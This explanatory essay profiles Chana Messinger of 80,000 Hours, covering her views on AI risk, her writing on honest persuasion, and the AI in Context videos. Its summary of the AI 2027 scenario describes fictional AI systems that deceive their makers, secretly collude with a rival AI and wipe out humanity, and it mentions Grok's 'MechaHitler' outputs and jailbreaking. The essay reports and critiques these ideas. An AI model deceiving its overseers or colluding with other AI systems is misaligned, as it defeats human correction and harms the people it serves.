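# Chana Messinger on explaining AI risk to a broad public

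## Chana Messinger's work and her view of AI risk

Chana Messinger is head of video at 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that researches and advises on careers that address large global problems and now focuses mainly on AI. Her team makes AI in Context, a YouTube channel about advanced AI and its dangers, which launched in July 2025 with Aric Floyd as host. She also writes often on the online forum of effective altruism (EA), a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find the most effective ways to help others. Before 80,000 Hours, she worked at the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), which supports the EA community through events, groups, the forum and a community health team.

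The channel's main subject is existential risk from AI, the risk that AI causes human extinction or permanently ruins humanity's prospects. The central worry is loss of control, where people can no longer correct or stop advanced AI systems. This worry is greatest for superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every kind of thinking, because people would be trying to restrain something that could outthink them. Messinger's job is to explain these risks to people who have given them little thought.

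### From teaching to video

Messinger came to this work from teaching. On her personal blog, she describes running a maths and ethics club for students. One week she hoped to get to logarithmic utility, the idea that each doubling of a person's money adds the same amount to their wellbeing, but the students wanted to talk about how much money very rich people have. One had heard that taking all the billionaires' money could end poverty, and Messinger proposed that they look it up, which she calls perhaps her favourite moment of the club. In 2021 she taught a class with Gavin Leech on the premise that people don't need permission to try things. At an EA conference in Oxford in 2022 she ran a workshop on what people do in their heads when they are criticised or confused. Another post walks through how to form an opinion from nothing, using Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter as the example. Nearly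 all of this teaching and writing is about how to form a view rather than which view to hold.

By 2022 she was on CEA's community health team, which tries to strengthen the EA community and address problems that could limit the good it does. Some of her forum writing from that period is about how members of the movement treat each other. *ChanaMessinger's Quick takes*, a thread of short notes begun in 2022, includes her February 2023 list of what makes forum arguments heated. The first item is fear on all sides. She thought that in many debates both camps feel outnumbered by a stronger majority, and that often both are right in different ways. She also included a passage by Ozzie Gooen, another forum member, about a loop in which people hold back their real opinions, misunderstand one another, assume bad intent and then act like adversaries.

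Before it had a video program, 80,000 Hours made two films of about ten minutes each, one on AI and one on catastrophic pandemics, which condensed its written profiles of those problems. Phoebe Brooks, a writer and director, developed the concept for each film, wrote the script, revised it with staff and outside experts, and hired the contractors who shot and finished it. Luisa Rodriguez, a host of the organisation's podcast, read the narration. Video appealed partly because of its cost. In its post about the films, 80,000 Hours estimated that each extra hour of total viewing time cost about a hundredth as much to promote as an extra hour spent on a written article, or about a tenth with production costs included. The organisation was still unsure whether to continue, and wondered whether short vertical clips for TikTok might work better.

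The program Messinger runs is a separate venture, as she and Floyd made clear in *80,000 Hours is producing AI in Context* (2025), when they launched it. They planned a mix of long and short videos on YouTube, Instagram and TikTok for thoughtful viewers who had lightly followed AI since ChatGPT came out and had not yet decided what to think. Messinger was also experimenting with short videos of her own and hadn't settled on their form.

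80,000 Hours introduced these long videos on the forum:

- **July 2025:** *We're Not Ready for Superintelligence*, on AI 2027, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025 and that narrates a rapid path to superintelligence.
- **October 2025:** a video on the days when Grok, Elon Musk's chatbot, called itself "MechaHitler" on Twitter, which Messinger presented in *The day Elon Musk's AI became a Nazi* (2025).
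- **2026:** a video on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superintelligence would wipe out humanity.

The third video took longest because the team attempted something more ambitious and chose not to publish during the holidays at the end of 2025. The 80,000 Hours post that accompanied the video described the team's roles. Floyd presents and interviews, and had questioned Soares for five hours. Brooks, who made the two earlier films, directs and edits, and had now joined full time. The team had also contracted a second editor and an animator, and hired Sage Bergerson as operations associate. Brooks, Floyd and an outside scriptwriter were to work on scripts in parallel, so that one slow video would no longer delay the next. Messinger leads the program and writes many of the public posts about its work. In *How AI in Context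 approaches thumbnails* (May 2026), she remarked that good designers were harder to find than the team had expected. 80,000 Hours was advertising more video jobs that month.

### What she believes about AI

In a note of June 2024, a year before the channel existed, Messinger said that Leopold Aschenbrenner's plan for an investment firm made her nervous. She described the firm as a cross between a hedge fund and a think tank. Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had just published *Situational Awareness*, a long series of essays on the approach of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people can. Messinger added that she had read only the parts of the essays relevant to the fund and could be quite wrong.

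Her first reason was that people who invest in AI make money when AI advances faster, so Aschenbrenner and his backers would have a reason to want speed even if it made AI less safe. She also worried about the backers themselves, and named Patrick Collison, a founder of the payments company Stripe, as someone who appeared to care more about economic and technological development than about the risks. She did credit Aschenbrenner with giving up OpenAI equity when he refused to sign a non-disclosure agreement, which is some evidence that money does not determine his choices.

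Her second reason was China. Aschenbrenner wanted the United States to keep a lead in AI, and Messinger thought that a fund built to support that lead, and to profit from it, would contribute to a race. She acknowledged that he wanted the lead in order to prevent a close race in which everyone abandons caution, and she thought the added risk would be low if better information security were enough to keep it. But he also considered a lead of even two months very important, which Messinger took to imply that America would have strong reasons to rush if it lost its comfortable lead. She also said she knew of no Chinese counterpart to *Situational Awareness*. She argued that whoever moves first in such a race also ensures that it happens, when cooperation might still have been possible.

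She then listed reasons the fund could be a good idea. EA and AI safety work needed a wider range of donors, and Aschenbrenner might give away his profits, although she had grown warier of plans to save the world by first becoming a billionaire. The fund could give him knowledge and contacts that would improve the think tank's work. He might also be right about China and about bringing in the US government. She named four considerations that could change her mind about whether he was right: the chances of international cooperation, the possibility of international bans, the probability of catastrophe from AI, and the odds of "muddling through" on alignment, the problem of making AI systems reliably pursue what people intend.

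Hauke Hillebrandt replied that buying shares in a company the size of Google hardly affects it, unlike backing the next Anthropic as a venture capitalist, and that a hedge fund can also bet against overvalued AI firms. This is a good answer to the fear that the fund's money would speed up research, but a weaker answer to Messinger's point, which was about what Aschenbrenner would have reason to want while governments were reading his essays. She also thought the influence of those essays probably mattered more than the fund. Aaron Scher's concern was closer to hers. He saw a conflict of interest in telling the public that AGI is near while opening a firm that gains when the public believes it, though he also saw some merit in people putting money behind their predictions.

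The 2024 note is almost too cautious. On 27 October 2026, Messinger (2026) wrote a forum comment in a very different tone. She wrote it in her personal capacity, though she had given colleagues the chance to suggest edits. "I think I might die, because we don't have control of AI," she wrote. She thought the reader, her parents and everyone else might die too, potentially very soon.

Messinger said "might" and gave no probability or date. Her position differs from the claim in the title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book that everyone dies. When 80,000 Hours introduced the video about the book, the team said that it did not agree with everything in it. Messinger has said elsewhere that her team has no very strong view on timing, but she gives enough weight to an early arrival of transformative AI that an average of more than three months per video seems too slow to her. The second video met that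 pace, but the third did not.

Messinger also fears dangers other than loss of control. In the October comment she said engineered pandemics and extreme concentration of power might be very near, and asked readers to picture Donald Trump, or a dictator, with a superintelligent army. A year earlier, outside her job, she was looking for people to work on preserving American democracy, though she did not connect that appeal to AI.

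In an older blog post, Messinger described a reaction between aversion and panic to worldviews that claim to reinterpret everything. One remedy she suggested was to ask what the world would look like if the view were true, then check its predictions. Her October comment is a little at odds with that advice, since she did none of this checking there. She took the danger as given, granted that readers might dispute it, and said she would be glad to have that argument. Her objection in the comment was to people who left the question aside.

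### The dispute over 80,000 Hours' focus on AI

The background to that quarrel is a decision 80,000 Hours made in March 2025. In *80,000 Hours is shifting its strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (2025), the organisation announced that it would put its proactive effort into helping people work on a safe transition to a world with AGI. It thought AI companies could plausibly build AGI by 2030, and that too little work was being done on the risks for a problem of that size. It would keep its older material on other causes online. It acknowledged that the choice was a bet and had costs.

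People had complained about 80,000 Hours' focus on AI before 2025. The forum's page on the organisation lists a November 2019 post that asks whether it focuses too much on AI risk. The 2025 decision made these complaints sharper. *The soul of EA is in trouble* treats the new strategy as the clearest sign of a wider decline, and also describes an EA retreat where AI safety research and AI policy filled most of the programme. It argues that comparing causes carefully was always central to 80,000 Hours, and arguably to EA, and that specialising in AI means declaring the comparison finished. Arden Koehler, the organisation's web director, replied that it is hard to stay open to changing course while pursuing the chosen course with enough focus to get anywhere, and that EA as a whole faces this difficulty.

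By October 2026, the argument had become partly about reputation. In *Effective Altruism is about asking questions*, Abi Olvera (2026) complained that the public now knows effective altruism (EA) for the claim that AI will kill everyone, a view many members do not share, even among those who work on AI safety. Olvera pointed instead to the roughly 340,000 lives saved by EA-backed health charities and to early funding for the campaign to build more housing in American cities.

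The post that Messinger answered on 27 October took a similar side. Going by her reply, it argued that EA consists in finding and thinking about the most effective ways to do good, and that by backing AI so heavily, 80,000 Hours cuts off other views of what those ways are in favour of concerns many people find esoteric. This argument has real force. A movement that exists to compare causes loses something when its best-known adviser stops comparing them, and newcomers who care about poverty or animals have less reason to stay. The argument also does not depend on AI risk being small, and the post did not argue that it was.

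Messinger objected to that silence. She agreed that EA is about finding the best ways to do good, but wrote that surely it is also about doing them. She could not be excited about a movement that saw the danger and failed to act, and she found the post "missing a very serious mood", though she recognised that its author wanted to protect something she also holds dear. As for shutting out other views, 80,000 Hours had published a ranked list of problems for over a decade, and in her view it was nothing new for it to have an opinion about what does the most good.

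The organisation's website partly supports her account. In September 2026 the menu on 80,000 Hours' *How to use your career to mitigate AI risk* still listed factory farming, global health and climate change among its core problems, alongside loss of control and extreme power concentration. But only AI careers had their own heading in the menu. The organisation was steering people towards AI, though it still offered material on other causes.

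In a separate comment, Messinger conceded more than in her October reply. She basically agreed that the switch was a loss for "cause neutral" EA, which favours no problem in advance, but thought it was right for the world. She said the crux was how imminent and severe the risk is, because anyone who thought it very near would find it hard to mourn the old approach. Many of her opponents probably do disagree with her about the risk, but others can accept everything she believes about AI and still disagree with her about institutions. One commenter on the March 2025 announcement found the new direction valuable, even exciting, but wished that 80,000 Hours had set it up as a sister organisation and kept a smaller service advising on every cause under the old name.

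Messinger's own earlier writing partly supports such critics. On her blog she once worried that EA might attract a lot of talent and then fail because everyone in it had made the same mistake. In November 2023 she wrote in her *Quick takes* about people who had planned their lives around earning to give, or taking a well-paid job to donate much of the income. 80,000 Hours had promoted that path in its early years and played it down from about 2015. When the movement later had more money and people began saying it needed talent more than funds, some of those donors lost standing among their peers, years before their plans could produce results. She thought EA's advice changes faster than people can act on it. She had no good remedy beyond being clearer about this, and she doubted that even a plain warning would get through, because it is hard to tell people that something is the best thing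 in the world to do and that it may look nearly useless next year.

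## Honesty when trying to persuade

Most of Messinger's notes on persuasion date from 2022 and 2023, when she worked at CEA, and most concern recruiting for EA rather than explaining AI risk. She did not run student groups herself and called her view an outsider's. The notes are still relevant to her later work on videos about AI, because recruiters and video makers are both convinced of something that sounds strange to their audience.

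### The evangelist's spreadsheet

In September 2022 Messinger asked forum readers to find flaws in her defence of systematic outreach. She imagined a Christian who approaches her on a college campus, smiles, asks about her interests and connects them all to Jesus. She later finds that the Christian has listed her in a spreadsheet as a "potential convert" and took the friendly questions from a blog post of top questions for evangelists. She wrote that she might well feel extremely weird about that, though less so than other people, because she kind of respects the hustle.

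She then described it from the evangelists' side. They care about saving people from hell, so they want to talk to people and build a community, using arguments they find persuasive. They compare approaches with others who want to do the same, and switch to better questions when somebody has them. After enough conversations they can't remember what each person said or wanted, so they start taking notes. They share the notes so that nobody has to keep repeating the same conversation, and mark who isn't interested so that colleagues can spend their time elsewhere. They point keen people to books and conferences, and try to keep out atheists who only want to cause trouble.

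Several of these steps are considerate, but the process still ends with the spreadsheet. Messinger admitted that her version was probably too charitable, since evangelists also set out to change minds and may lose interest in people who don't share their excitement, but she found that reasonable too. She had heard of EA groups doing similar things, such as giving a fully scripted introductory talk, logging conversations in a spreadsheet, or ordering their events from the least weird ideas to the most, though she was surer of some of these reports than of others.

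Messinger had posted her own template in January 2022, an outline for hour-long calls with people new to EA. In the outline, she starts by asking about their relationship to the movement, has many of them spend five minutes listing more career options, and sometimes tries to raise their ambitions. She also tells some of them that most EA work and money goes to things other than what interests them. She published the outline so that others could use or improve it, and it is hard to imagine a caller being very upset to find it.

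For contrast, she described a process that seemed bad to her:

1. The organisers want as many EAs as possible.
2. They use arguments, framings and examples that they don't think hold up but that get people to join.
3. They make people feel weird and bad for disagreeing, on purpose or not.
4. They encourage people to repress their disagreements.
5. They get energy and labour from people who won't endorse having given it in a few years, or wouldn't if they knew what the organisers know.

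She thought the last three were the worst and was most emphatic about the fifth. She thought wanting numbers was a reasonable consequence of believing in the cause, as long as groups cooperate and don't ruin things for everyone else. She did not think EAs used arguments they didn't believe, and had included that to mark the far extreme. She thought shaming people and getting them to bury their doubts were bad but hard to avoid.

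The fifth mark is demanding because a group can do this harm without lying. For example, the donors in Messinger's 2023 note had followed good-faith advice, and some ended up feeling jerked around. On the day she wrote the list, she also advised newcomers not to let their feet go faster than their brains, in case they looked around after two years, believed none of it and felt tricked.

The forum member elifland thought Messinger had been too easy on the first mark. The commenter argued that some people add far more to a community than others, and that adding enough of the wrong people, especially too quickly, could do more harm than good. Messinger later told another commenter that she didn't want to maximise numbers either, but wanted especially thoughtful people who know which of the ideas they accept and where they are uncertain.

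### The red face test

Messinger found it hard to say what separates a good process of persuasion from a bad one. She warned that the two can feel similar from the inside and that a good one can look bad from the outside. She considered treating people as ends, but didn't know where that obligation stops. Acting in the other person's interests didn't work as a test either, because she wasn't doing that. She thought life in EA had a decent chance of being less pleasant than what the person was doing before.

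She leaned towards what she called the red face test, which you pass if people who knew your motives would mostly not be bothered. Evangelists who take notes to avoid pestering anyone would probably pass, but organisers who befriend a student only to fill a quota would not.

Messinger's own hard case for the test was digital sentience, the possibility that computer programs could have experiences and so matter morally. Some people in EA do a lot for the sake of such minds. A student who learned that this was the reason behind a friendly chat might be quite bothered, even though nobody had done anything wrong. A motive can therefore fail the test because it is strange as well as because it is in bad faith. Messinger said that the test didn't really solve this problem, and that it would be inappropriate to be too explicit about many things.

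That last remark worried elifland, who agreed that nobody should put up a website listing all their most controversial beliefs. But digital sentience is central to how many longtermists, who give great weight to the far future, see the world, and elifland doubted that hearing about it would put off many of the most promising people for long, even if their first reaction was "huh??". Messinger replied that she had conflated two points. Digital sentience should definitely come up, but maybe not first, because it isn't the deciding factor for most people. The things she would leave unsaid were more like an organiser's detailed, changing assessment of a person, though she thought even then it might be very good to tell people that someone is assessing them.

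That answer lets the test handle the hard case, since saying something late is different from never saying it. Another weakness is that persuasion changes the person whose objections the test relies on. A student whom the group has won over will probably forgive how it was done, while one who walked away may resent even honest methods. The fifth mark helps a little because it concerns what people will think years later, when the enthusiasm may have worn off.

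### Arguing from the listener's cruxes

A crux is a consideration that would change a person's mind if it turned out differently. People discussing the same conclusion often have different cruxes. Suppose a speaker worries about AI mainly because it might kill everyone, while the listener cares much more about dictators. May the speaker talk only about dictators? Messinger raised the general question under her second mark, called it complicated and left it open.

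The commenter elifland thought it was often fine to talk about other people's cruxes, the points their views depend on, but warned against "Goodharting", which means pushing so hard on a measure that it stops tracking what you wanted. Here that would mean tuning the message to convert as many people as fast as possible, when the aim was a healthy community. Another commenter, Lorenzo, insisted that it is bad to use arguments you think are unsound. He said this can lead to work people later regret, and he doubted that people who join for the wrong reasons are much use in the long run. Messinger agreed about unsound arguments. She had only meant that answering a crux you don't share might look similar from outside, and she wasn't sure even of that.

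Nobody in the exchange stated a rule, but one follows fairly easily. A speaker can use a sound argument that isn't their own main reason, and the listener has little to complain about if the speaker believes the argument and would say, when asked, that something else weighs more. The speaker in the example can talk about dictators as long as they don't hide their fear of extinction.

Messinger and Lorenzo disagreed more about doubt. Lorenzo thought that EA differs from a cult because it takes seriously that it could be wrong, whether about bednets, AI being the most important problem, or population ethics. Lorenzo also wanted to help people pursue their own values, and saw no reason to think that an EA's values were more likely to be correct than anyone else's. Messinger agreed only partly. She wasn't particularly uncertain about some things in EA, and she didn't want to pretend otherwise.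 Arguments had changed some of her own values, and she thought that some people are wrong about theirs.

She is right that faking doubt is dishonest. A presenter who thinks AI may well kill everyone, but stages an even-handed debate to seem reasonable, misleads the audience. But Lorenzo's point still stands, because the evangelist on the campus is also sincere and has no doubts to hide. People can be honest about how confident they are without having good reason for that confidence. Messinger herself later lists recruiters who are overconfident, or who don't understand the arguments they repeat, among the possible reasons for people's discomfort with outreach.

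A commenter called Tiger Lava Lamp proposed a clearer rule, that people should be systematic about where they put their effort, such as which students to follow up with, but keep the conversation itself unsystematic and authentic. Messinger asked how the rule would apply to someone who talks about animal welfare because they know the other person is especially interested in it. The rule would rule out nearly every scripted video, since the presenter plans everything in advance and can't ask viewers what would change their minds.

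Messinger kept looking for honest ways to fit a message to its audience. To explain EA to friends and family during a job search, she settled on "ambitious altruism". Saying that she wanted to do something more ambitious than helping one person went over better than saying that helping one person isn't effective. She noted that the phrase only partly conveys EA's idea of doing the most good, though it does suggest that anyone who could do more with the same resources has room to be more ambitious. In July 2023 she also asked the forum for good "translated arguments", meaning arguments reworked for readers with different concepts and a different style. She was thinking of arguments that fail to get through to EAs.

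### Openness and earnestness

Messinger's main remedy is to tell people what you are doing. She drafted some lines for organisers to use, provided they are true. Organisers can explain that the introductory talk is a standard one, which helps the group not to miss important ideas or caveats. They can ask to take notes that colleagues can see, so that the group doesn't repeat itself or become annoying. They can also say that the early dinners cover the less weird ideas and that a wider range comes later. If someone complains that only people who seem keen on EA get funding or help, the organiser can say that she has a particular project and wants to find others who are excited by it, and that people who discover it isn't for them have learned something worth knowing.

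These lines were first drafts, and she didn't claim that openness fixes every problem. It takes skill to notice when being explicit is unhelpful, and speakers have to think their work is valuable and needs no apology. The speaker asks permission only in the line about notes. In the other lines, the speaker describes a practice the listener can't change, though a student who knows at the first dinner that stranger ideas are coming can at least leave early.

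Messinger also wants people to say how they know a thing, even if the answer is as unimpressive as "I read the title of a youtube video". She mostly does this herself. When she posted a reading list in 2022 on the case for AI risk, she said it came from a better-read friend of the movement and that she hadn't read most of it. In September 2025 she predicted that Yudkowsky and Soares's book might be a very big deal, and said this was mostly "on vibes". She then passed on a chatbot's guess that about 5,000 pre-orders meant 8,000 to 15,000 sales in the first week, and said she didn't know whether that was a lot.

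In October 2022 Messinger admitted that she sometimes treats a question as a move in a game and gives the answer that steers the conversation where she wants it to go. She was trying to answer the question as asked instead. She liked to hear phrases such as "I'd change my mind if" and "What could we bet on?", which give the other person something specific to challenge. She also thought that a conversation meant to settle a decision works poorly when people can't say no, and she admired those who could disagree breezily, without first announcing that their view would be unpopular. In 2023 she suggested using podcasts to let people explain their decisions, including ones they wouldn't make again, because the format allows longer and more natural explanations.

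Messinger groups all this under earnestness, which means saying what you think and why, where you are confident or confused, and how you feel. She found it "shockingly effective", far more so than she had expected, at least in her own social circle. That qualification matters because people in EA value candour. Admitting that you only read a headline can raise your standing with them, but it may make a stranger on YouTube stop watching. Recommending sincerity because it works is also somewhat awkward, since someone who is sincere for effect is being strategic again.

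A commenter on the channel's launch post asked how the team decides how "doom-y" to sound to people who know little about AI. Being earnest seems to mean sounding as worried as you are. Messinger did this in an October 2026 comment, which she introduced as "a bit more raw than usual", when she wrote that she might die because of AI. But she was writing to people who already knew the arguments, and someone who had never heard them would learn from the comment only that she was afraid.

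### Being too convincing

Honest persuasion can also work too well. For a while Messinger had promoted introducing people to EA by "nerdsniping", which means giving curious people a problem so interesting that they can't leave it alone. She liked this approach because such people come up with their own ideas. But a conference in Oxford in March 2022 made her think that a large part of EA's appeal is that it offers people who are searching for a worldview one that is coherent and more candid than much of what they find elsewhere. That is useful for a recruiter to know, but she also took it as a reason for anyone who doesn't want to be "too convincing" to be wary.

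The worry is reasonable, and openness does little to address it. Someone eager for a worldview may accept all of it after checking a small part, and the speaker's honesty makes this more likely. Messinger addressed the listener's side of the problem when she advised people moving to an EA hub that summer to keep track of which ideas they had only heard, which they had discussed at length and which they had really thought through. People there both are and seem really smart, she wrote, so it is easy to just believe them. In *Trust is a two-argument function*, Messinger (2023) wrote that she would rather talk about trusting someone in a particular domain than in general, because one strength can make everything else a person says seem more credible.

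In September 2023, Messinger posted a wish for a weekly update that put AI news in context, which would help readers do some of this checking for AI. It would tell them whether AI was moving faster or slower than people had expected six months earlier, and why a given event was surprising. It might also track AI systems' results on standard tests and collect odds from forecasting sites such as Metaculus and Manifold. The newsletters she knew mostly covered new developments in depth, and the closest thing she had seen was a single post called *Language models surprised us*. She thought the job seemed hard and perhaps not worth the effort. Other forum members replied with newsletters that did parts of it.

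The plan for AI in Context partly reflects this wish. In their launch post, Messinger and Floyd described ChatGPT as one point in a broader trend and said they wanted to catch people up on where it was going, with "humor, earnestness, and nuance". But they also wanted to go further and give viewers a framework that they thought explained events better than calling AI hype or arguing for the fastest possible development. Viewers can compare last year's forecast with what happened, but a framework is much harder to check, so they have to rely more on whoever is offering it. Messinger and Floyd were open about this difficulty, and chose a story for their first video partly because most of its viewers would have no reason to trust them yet.

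## Telling a story before making the argument

In the channel's launch post, Messinger and Floyd briefly explained why they opened with AI 2027 rather than with a direct account of the danger. Set out in steps, their reasoning is:

1. People who come across a new channel don't know who makes it and don't yet trust its makers' views.
2. A video on why AI might pose an existential risk may need viewers who already have that trust.
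3. A compelling story needs less of it, because people want to know what happens next whatever they think of the presenter.
4. So a new channel should begin with a story.

They stated the second step tentatively and left part of the third implicit. They also chose AI 2027 because the written scenario had already reached an unusual number of people outside EA, and because they wanted to introduce the public to the people who had been anticipating these dangers for years. 80,000 Hours said in its newsletter announcement, *The AI 2027 scenario and what it means* (2025), that it was time for the broader public to join the conversation about fast AI progress.

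Messinger and Floyd wanted viewers to come away with four ideas: superintelligence is plausible, it might come soon, it might determine much of how the coming decades go, and it is not on track to go well. People dispute each of these claims, and the team relied on a story to get them across.

### From the scenario to the experts

In *We're not ready for superintelligence*, a video released on 9 July, Floyd (2025) spends nearly four minutes on the AI available that summer and the few companies with the resources to build AGI. Floyd also introduces Daniel Kokotajlo, who led the work on AI 2027, as someone whose earlier predictions about AI had turned out well. The AI 2027 scenario then takes up about 23 of the video's roughly 35 minutes, according to the chapter times in Video Highlight's outline, *We're Not Ready for Superintelligence*.

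The story follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company that uses each AI system to speed up work on the next. Chinese operatives steal a system called Agent-2 in February 2027. OpenBrain then runs 200,000 copies of Agent-3, which together match 50,000 top software engineers working at 30 times human speed. Agent-3 learns to deceive its makers, who see better test results and think they have made it more honest. Its successor, Agent-4, has goals that conflict with humanity's. When researchers find evidence of this, a committee must decide whether to stop using it.

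The scenario has two endings. In one, the committee votes six to four to carry on. Agent-4 designs Agent-5, which secretly cooperates with its Chinese counterpart. The resulting system reshapes the world for its own ends and wipes out humanity, without malice. In the other, OpenBrain slows down, goes back to older systems and builds safer ones that people can oversee. By 2028 it has an AI that is smarter than humans and shares their goals. People become rich, but fewer than a dozen control most of the Earth's resources.

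After telling the story, Floyd says he doubts that events will follow this exact path. He also reports doubts about how easily the people in the scenario align their AI, and says superhuman AI might not arrive until 2031 or later. He says experts disagree mainly about when the world will change so drastically, and much less about whether it will. In the last few minutes, viewers hear that companies shouldn't build superhuman AI until they can make it safe and democratically accountable. Floyd encourages viewers to learn more and talk to the people around them. The description links to careers advice, a two-hour course, a tool for contacting politicians and a guide for families who want to be better prepared.

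AI 2027 presented 2027 as a plausible year for all this. It was not the median forecast of Kokotajlo and his co-authors, meaning the year by which they thought all this was as likely as not to have happened. They updated their forecasting model in May 2025, and Kokotajlo moved his own median to 2028. The video's description links to both changes.

### Does a story need less trust?

One reader of the launch post had the opposite intuition. They thought an audience has to trust the presenter more to accept a specific set of predictions than to accept an abstract model, if the model's assumptions and the alternative explanations are stated openly. Someone answered that the team had been right "empirically", presumably because the video drew millions of views. Messinger doesn't appear to have replied.

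Both could be right, because they are talking about different kinds of trust. A stranger needs very little trust to watch a good story, and the size of the audience supports the team on that point. Believing the story takes more trust, and view counts don't measure belief. A detailed story is harder still to believe. If a scenario has ten steps, each 80 per cent likely once the earlier ones have happened, the chance that all ten happen is only about 11 per cent. The broad conclusion may still be likely, since other events could lead to it. But viewers then need to know which steps the conclusion depends on, and that is hard to tell from a plot.

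The story moved people. A LessWrong reader who already knew the written scenario felt more emotion watching the video. Someone else had been avoiding AI 2027 to protect their mental health and found Floyd's version approachable. But another viewer said that stories like this sensationalise the issue. They also described a dread that there was nothing they could do, and expected it to be worse for the many young people on YouTube.

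Other viewers weren't won over. A forum member critical of AI 2027 showed the video to some people they knew, who dismissed the channel as more AI hype or doom. This is direct evidence against the idea that a story gets past distrust, though it comes from a few people the critic chose. Ben and Vaden, who host the podcast Increments, also treated the video as hype in an episode about it, *Disbelieving AI 2027*. *Superintelligence?*, a critique on a University of Texas website, called the video important but "wildly speculative", and added that being a bit dramatic was perhaps the point.

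In *Retrospective and Learnings from AI in Context's First Two Videos*, Messinger (2025) listed similar complaints from YouTube commenters. Some found the video too speculative or alarmist, some disliked how it framed the United States and China, and others thought its makers were too ready to believe that language models could lead to superintelligence. She also linked to a critique by Matt Reardon, which she summarised as mostly about the video "not making an argument". She didn't answer the complaints or the critique.

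Reardon's criticism, at least as Messinger reports it, is a little too strong. Floyd interrupts the scenario four times to explain feedback loops, the written reasoning that AI models produce before they answer, cases of real AI systems misbehaving, and how an AI can end up with the wrong goals. These sidebars are parts of an argument, but together they last less than five minutes, and the one on real misbehaviour lasts 22 seconds. They mostly explain how a step in the story could happen, which is easier than showing that it probably will.

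A commenter on the retrospective described in more detail what was missing. They said that a video about AI 2027 should put three caveats up front:

- The scenario depends heavily on its authors' subjective guesses, so anyone who doesn't share or trust those guesses has little reason to accept its conclusions.
- Critics say the authors' modelling choices largely fix the forecast, whatever data they put in.
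- The forecast leans on a graph from the research group METR, which tracks how long a task AI systems can complete, measured by the time it takes people. Several writers have criticised the graph's methods.

The commenter also thought the video made experts sound more united than they were. In a 2025 survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, 76 per cent of respondents thought existing approaches were unlikely to scale up to AGI. In a late 2023 survey by the research group AI Impacts, the surveyed researchers' median dates for AGI were 20 to 90 years later than in the scenario. The commenter added that Yann LeCun and Richard Sutton, both winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, think the AI safety community is misguided about the danger.

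AI has advanced a lot since both surveys, so they are now weak evidence about when AGI will arrive. But viewers in July 2025 would have understood the scenario better if they had known that many researchers expected much slower progress. Floyd gave some caveats, but most came after the story, about 26 minutes in. Since views lasted about ten minutes on average, at most about four in ten can have reached that point, unless people skipped ahead. Moving the main doubts into the first few minutes would have had little downside, although it might have weakened the opening. Messinger doesn't seem to have replied to this comment.

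Another forum writer objected to arguing by narrative. They argued that a story can make its ending feel inevitable because each event follows naturally from the last, but that someone else can always write a story with a different ending. They accepted that stories can help people understand evidence, and asked only that nobody treat them as evidence. AI 2027 partly avoids the problem by having two endings. But in both, superintelligence arrives within a few years, which is the claim sceptics most dispute. Viewers see that people could choose better or worse, but they don't see a version in which progress stalls.

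### A story that really happened

The second video, on Grok's "MechaHitler" episode, avoids part of this problem because its main events are real. In July 2025 the chatbot changed from a fairly neutral commentator into a Nazi-minded troll that sexually harassed people. The team says Musk's company xAI had accidentally given Grok the wrong system prompt, the standing instructions a chatbot receives before any user's message. By their account, the wrong prompt was surprisingly close to the one xAI had intended.

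When 80,000 Hours introduced the video on the forum, Messinger called the incident "by turns grim and funny" and an excuse to discuss other subjects, including loss of control, concentration of power, competition between AI companies, xAI's safety record and jailbreaking, which means tricking a chatbot into ignoring its rules. The video also follows Musk's change from a leading advocate of caution into "something more…mixed". Messinger explained that the team likes to choose subjects this way, looking for stories they can attach important technical points to and avoiding pure explainers.

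The team also wanted to see whether it could write its own story. For the first video, it had borrowed a plot from experts and from Scott Alexander, a well-known blogger who co-wrote AI 2027. This time it had to judge how much argument a YouTube audience would accept, and whether people it trusted would find the result too thin. Messinger said the team had left out "a million points and counterarguments". It had also trimmed the Grok story, and she wondered whether part of such a video's value is being able to say that it tells the whole story.

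Reardon thought this video did better than the first at making an argument. Viewers can look up what Grok posted, which they can't do with events set in 2027. But the incident supports only some of the points the team used it to make. It is good evidence that a company can release a chatbot to millions of people without being able to predict its behavior. It is much weaker evidence about superintelligence, since Grok wasn't pursuing a plan and xAI could still change its instructions. To get from Grok to superintelligence, viewers need the kind of general argument the team had been reluctant to open with.

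Messinger listed "too speculative" among the complaints about the first video but not about the second, which told a true story. She listed alarmism for both, so that didn't protect the team from the charge of alarmism.

Most of the new complaints were about Musk. Some viewers thought the team had been too soft on him, and one wondered whether this was for legal reasons. Others thought it had been too hard on him, or had made the subject "political" or "woke". Still others thought the team had given too much benefit of the doubt, and rejected the idea that nobody had meant to make Grok behave badly. Messinger found the comments fairly balanced between the two sides and was pleased that few people seemed angry. She thought the team had handled a tricky subject with nuance.

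That may be so, but complaints from both sides don't prove it. A presenter can annoy both camps equally and still be wrong about whether anyone at xAI meant Grok to behave that way. The balance of complaints is better evidence about tone than about accuracy, and a channel that wants an audience across American politics has reason to welcome that balance.

### Making the whole argument

By early 2026 the team felt it had been "circling around the central message". In *New Video*, Messinger and Floyd (2026) said they wanted to go through, at least once, the whole argument for existential risk from loss of control, or "at least one whole argument" for it. Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* made that convenient. The change fits their original reasoning, because after two popular videos the team could ask viewers for more trust than it could when the channel was new.

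The book's core argument is short. *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, a critical review in The Argument, describes an AI that is smarter than any human who has ever lived, can do anything a human has done, and can form and carry out long-term plans. If that AI doesn't specifically prefer that people live happily ever after, humanity loses. The reviewer thought this was the book's strongest part, but wished it had done far more to spell out and defend some of its other assumptions. The argument is conditional, so someone can accept it completely and still doubt that anyone will soon build such an AI, or that it would be so indifferent to people.

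The team still used a story to make the argument. They adapted the fictional scenario at the centre of the book, about an AI called Sable, and added real research on what current AI systems can do. The video also explains the argument itself. When Floyd interviewed Soares, the team wanted to understand Soares's entire worldview rather than get a summary of the book.

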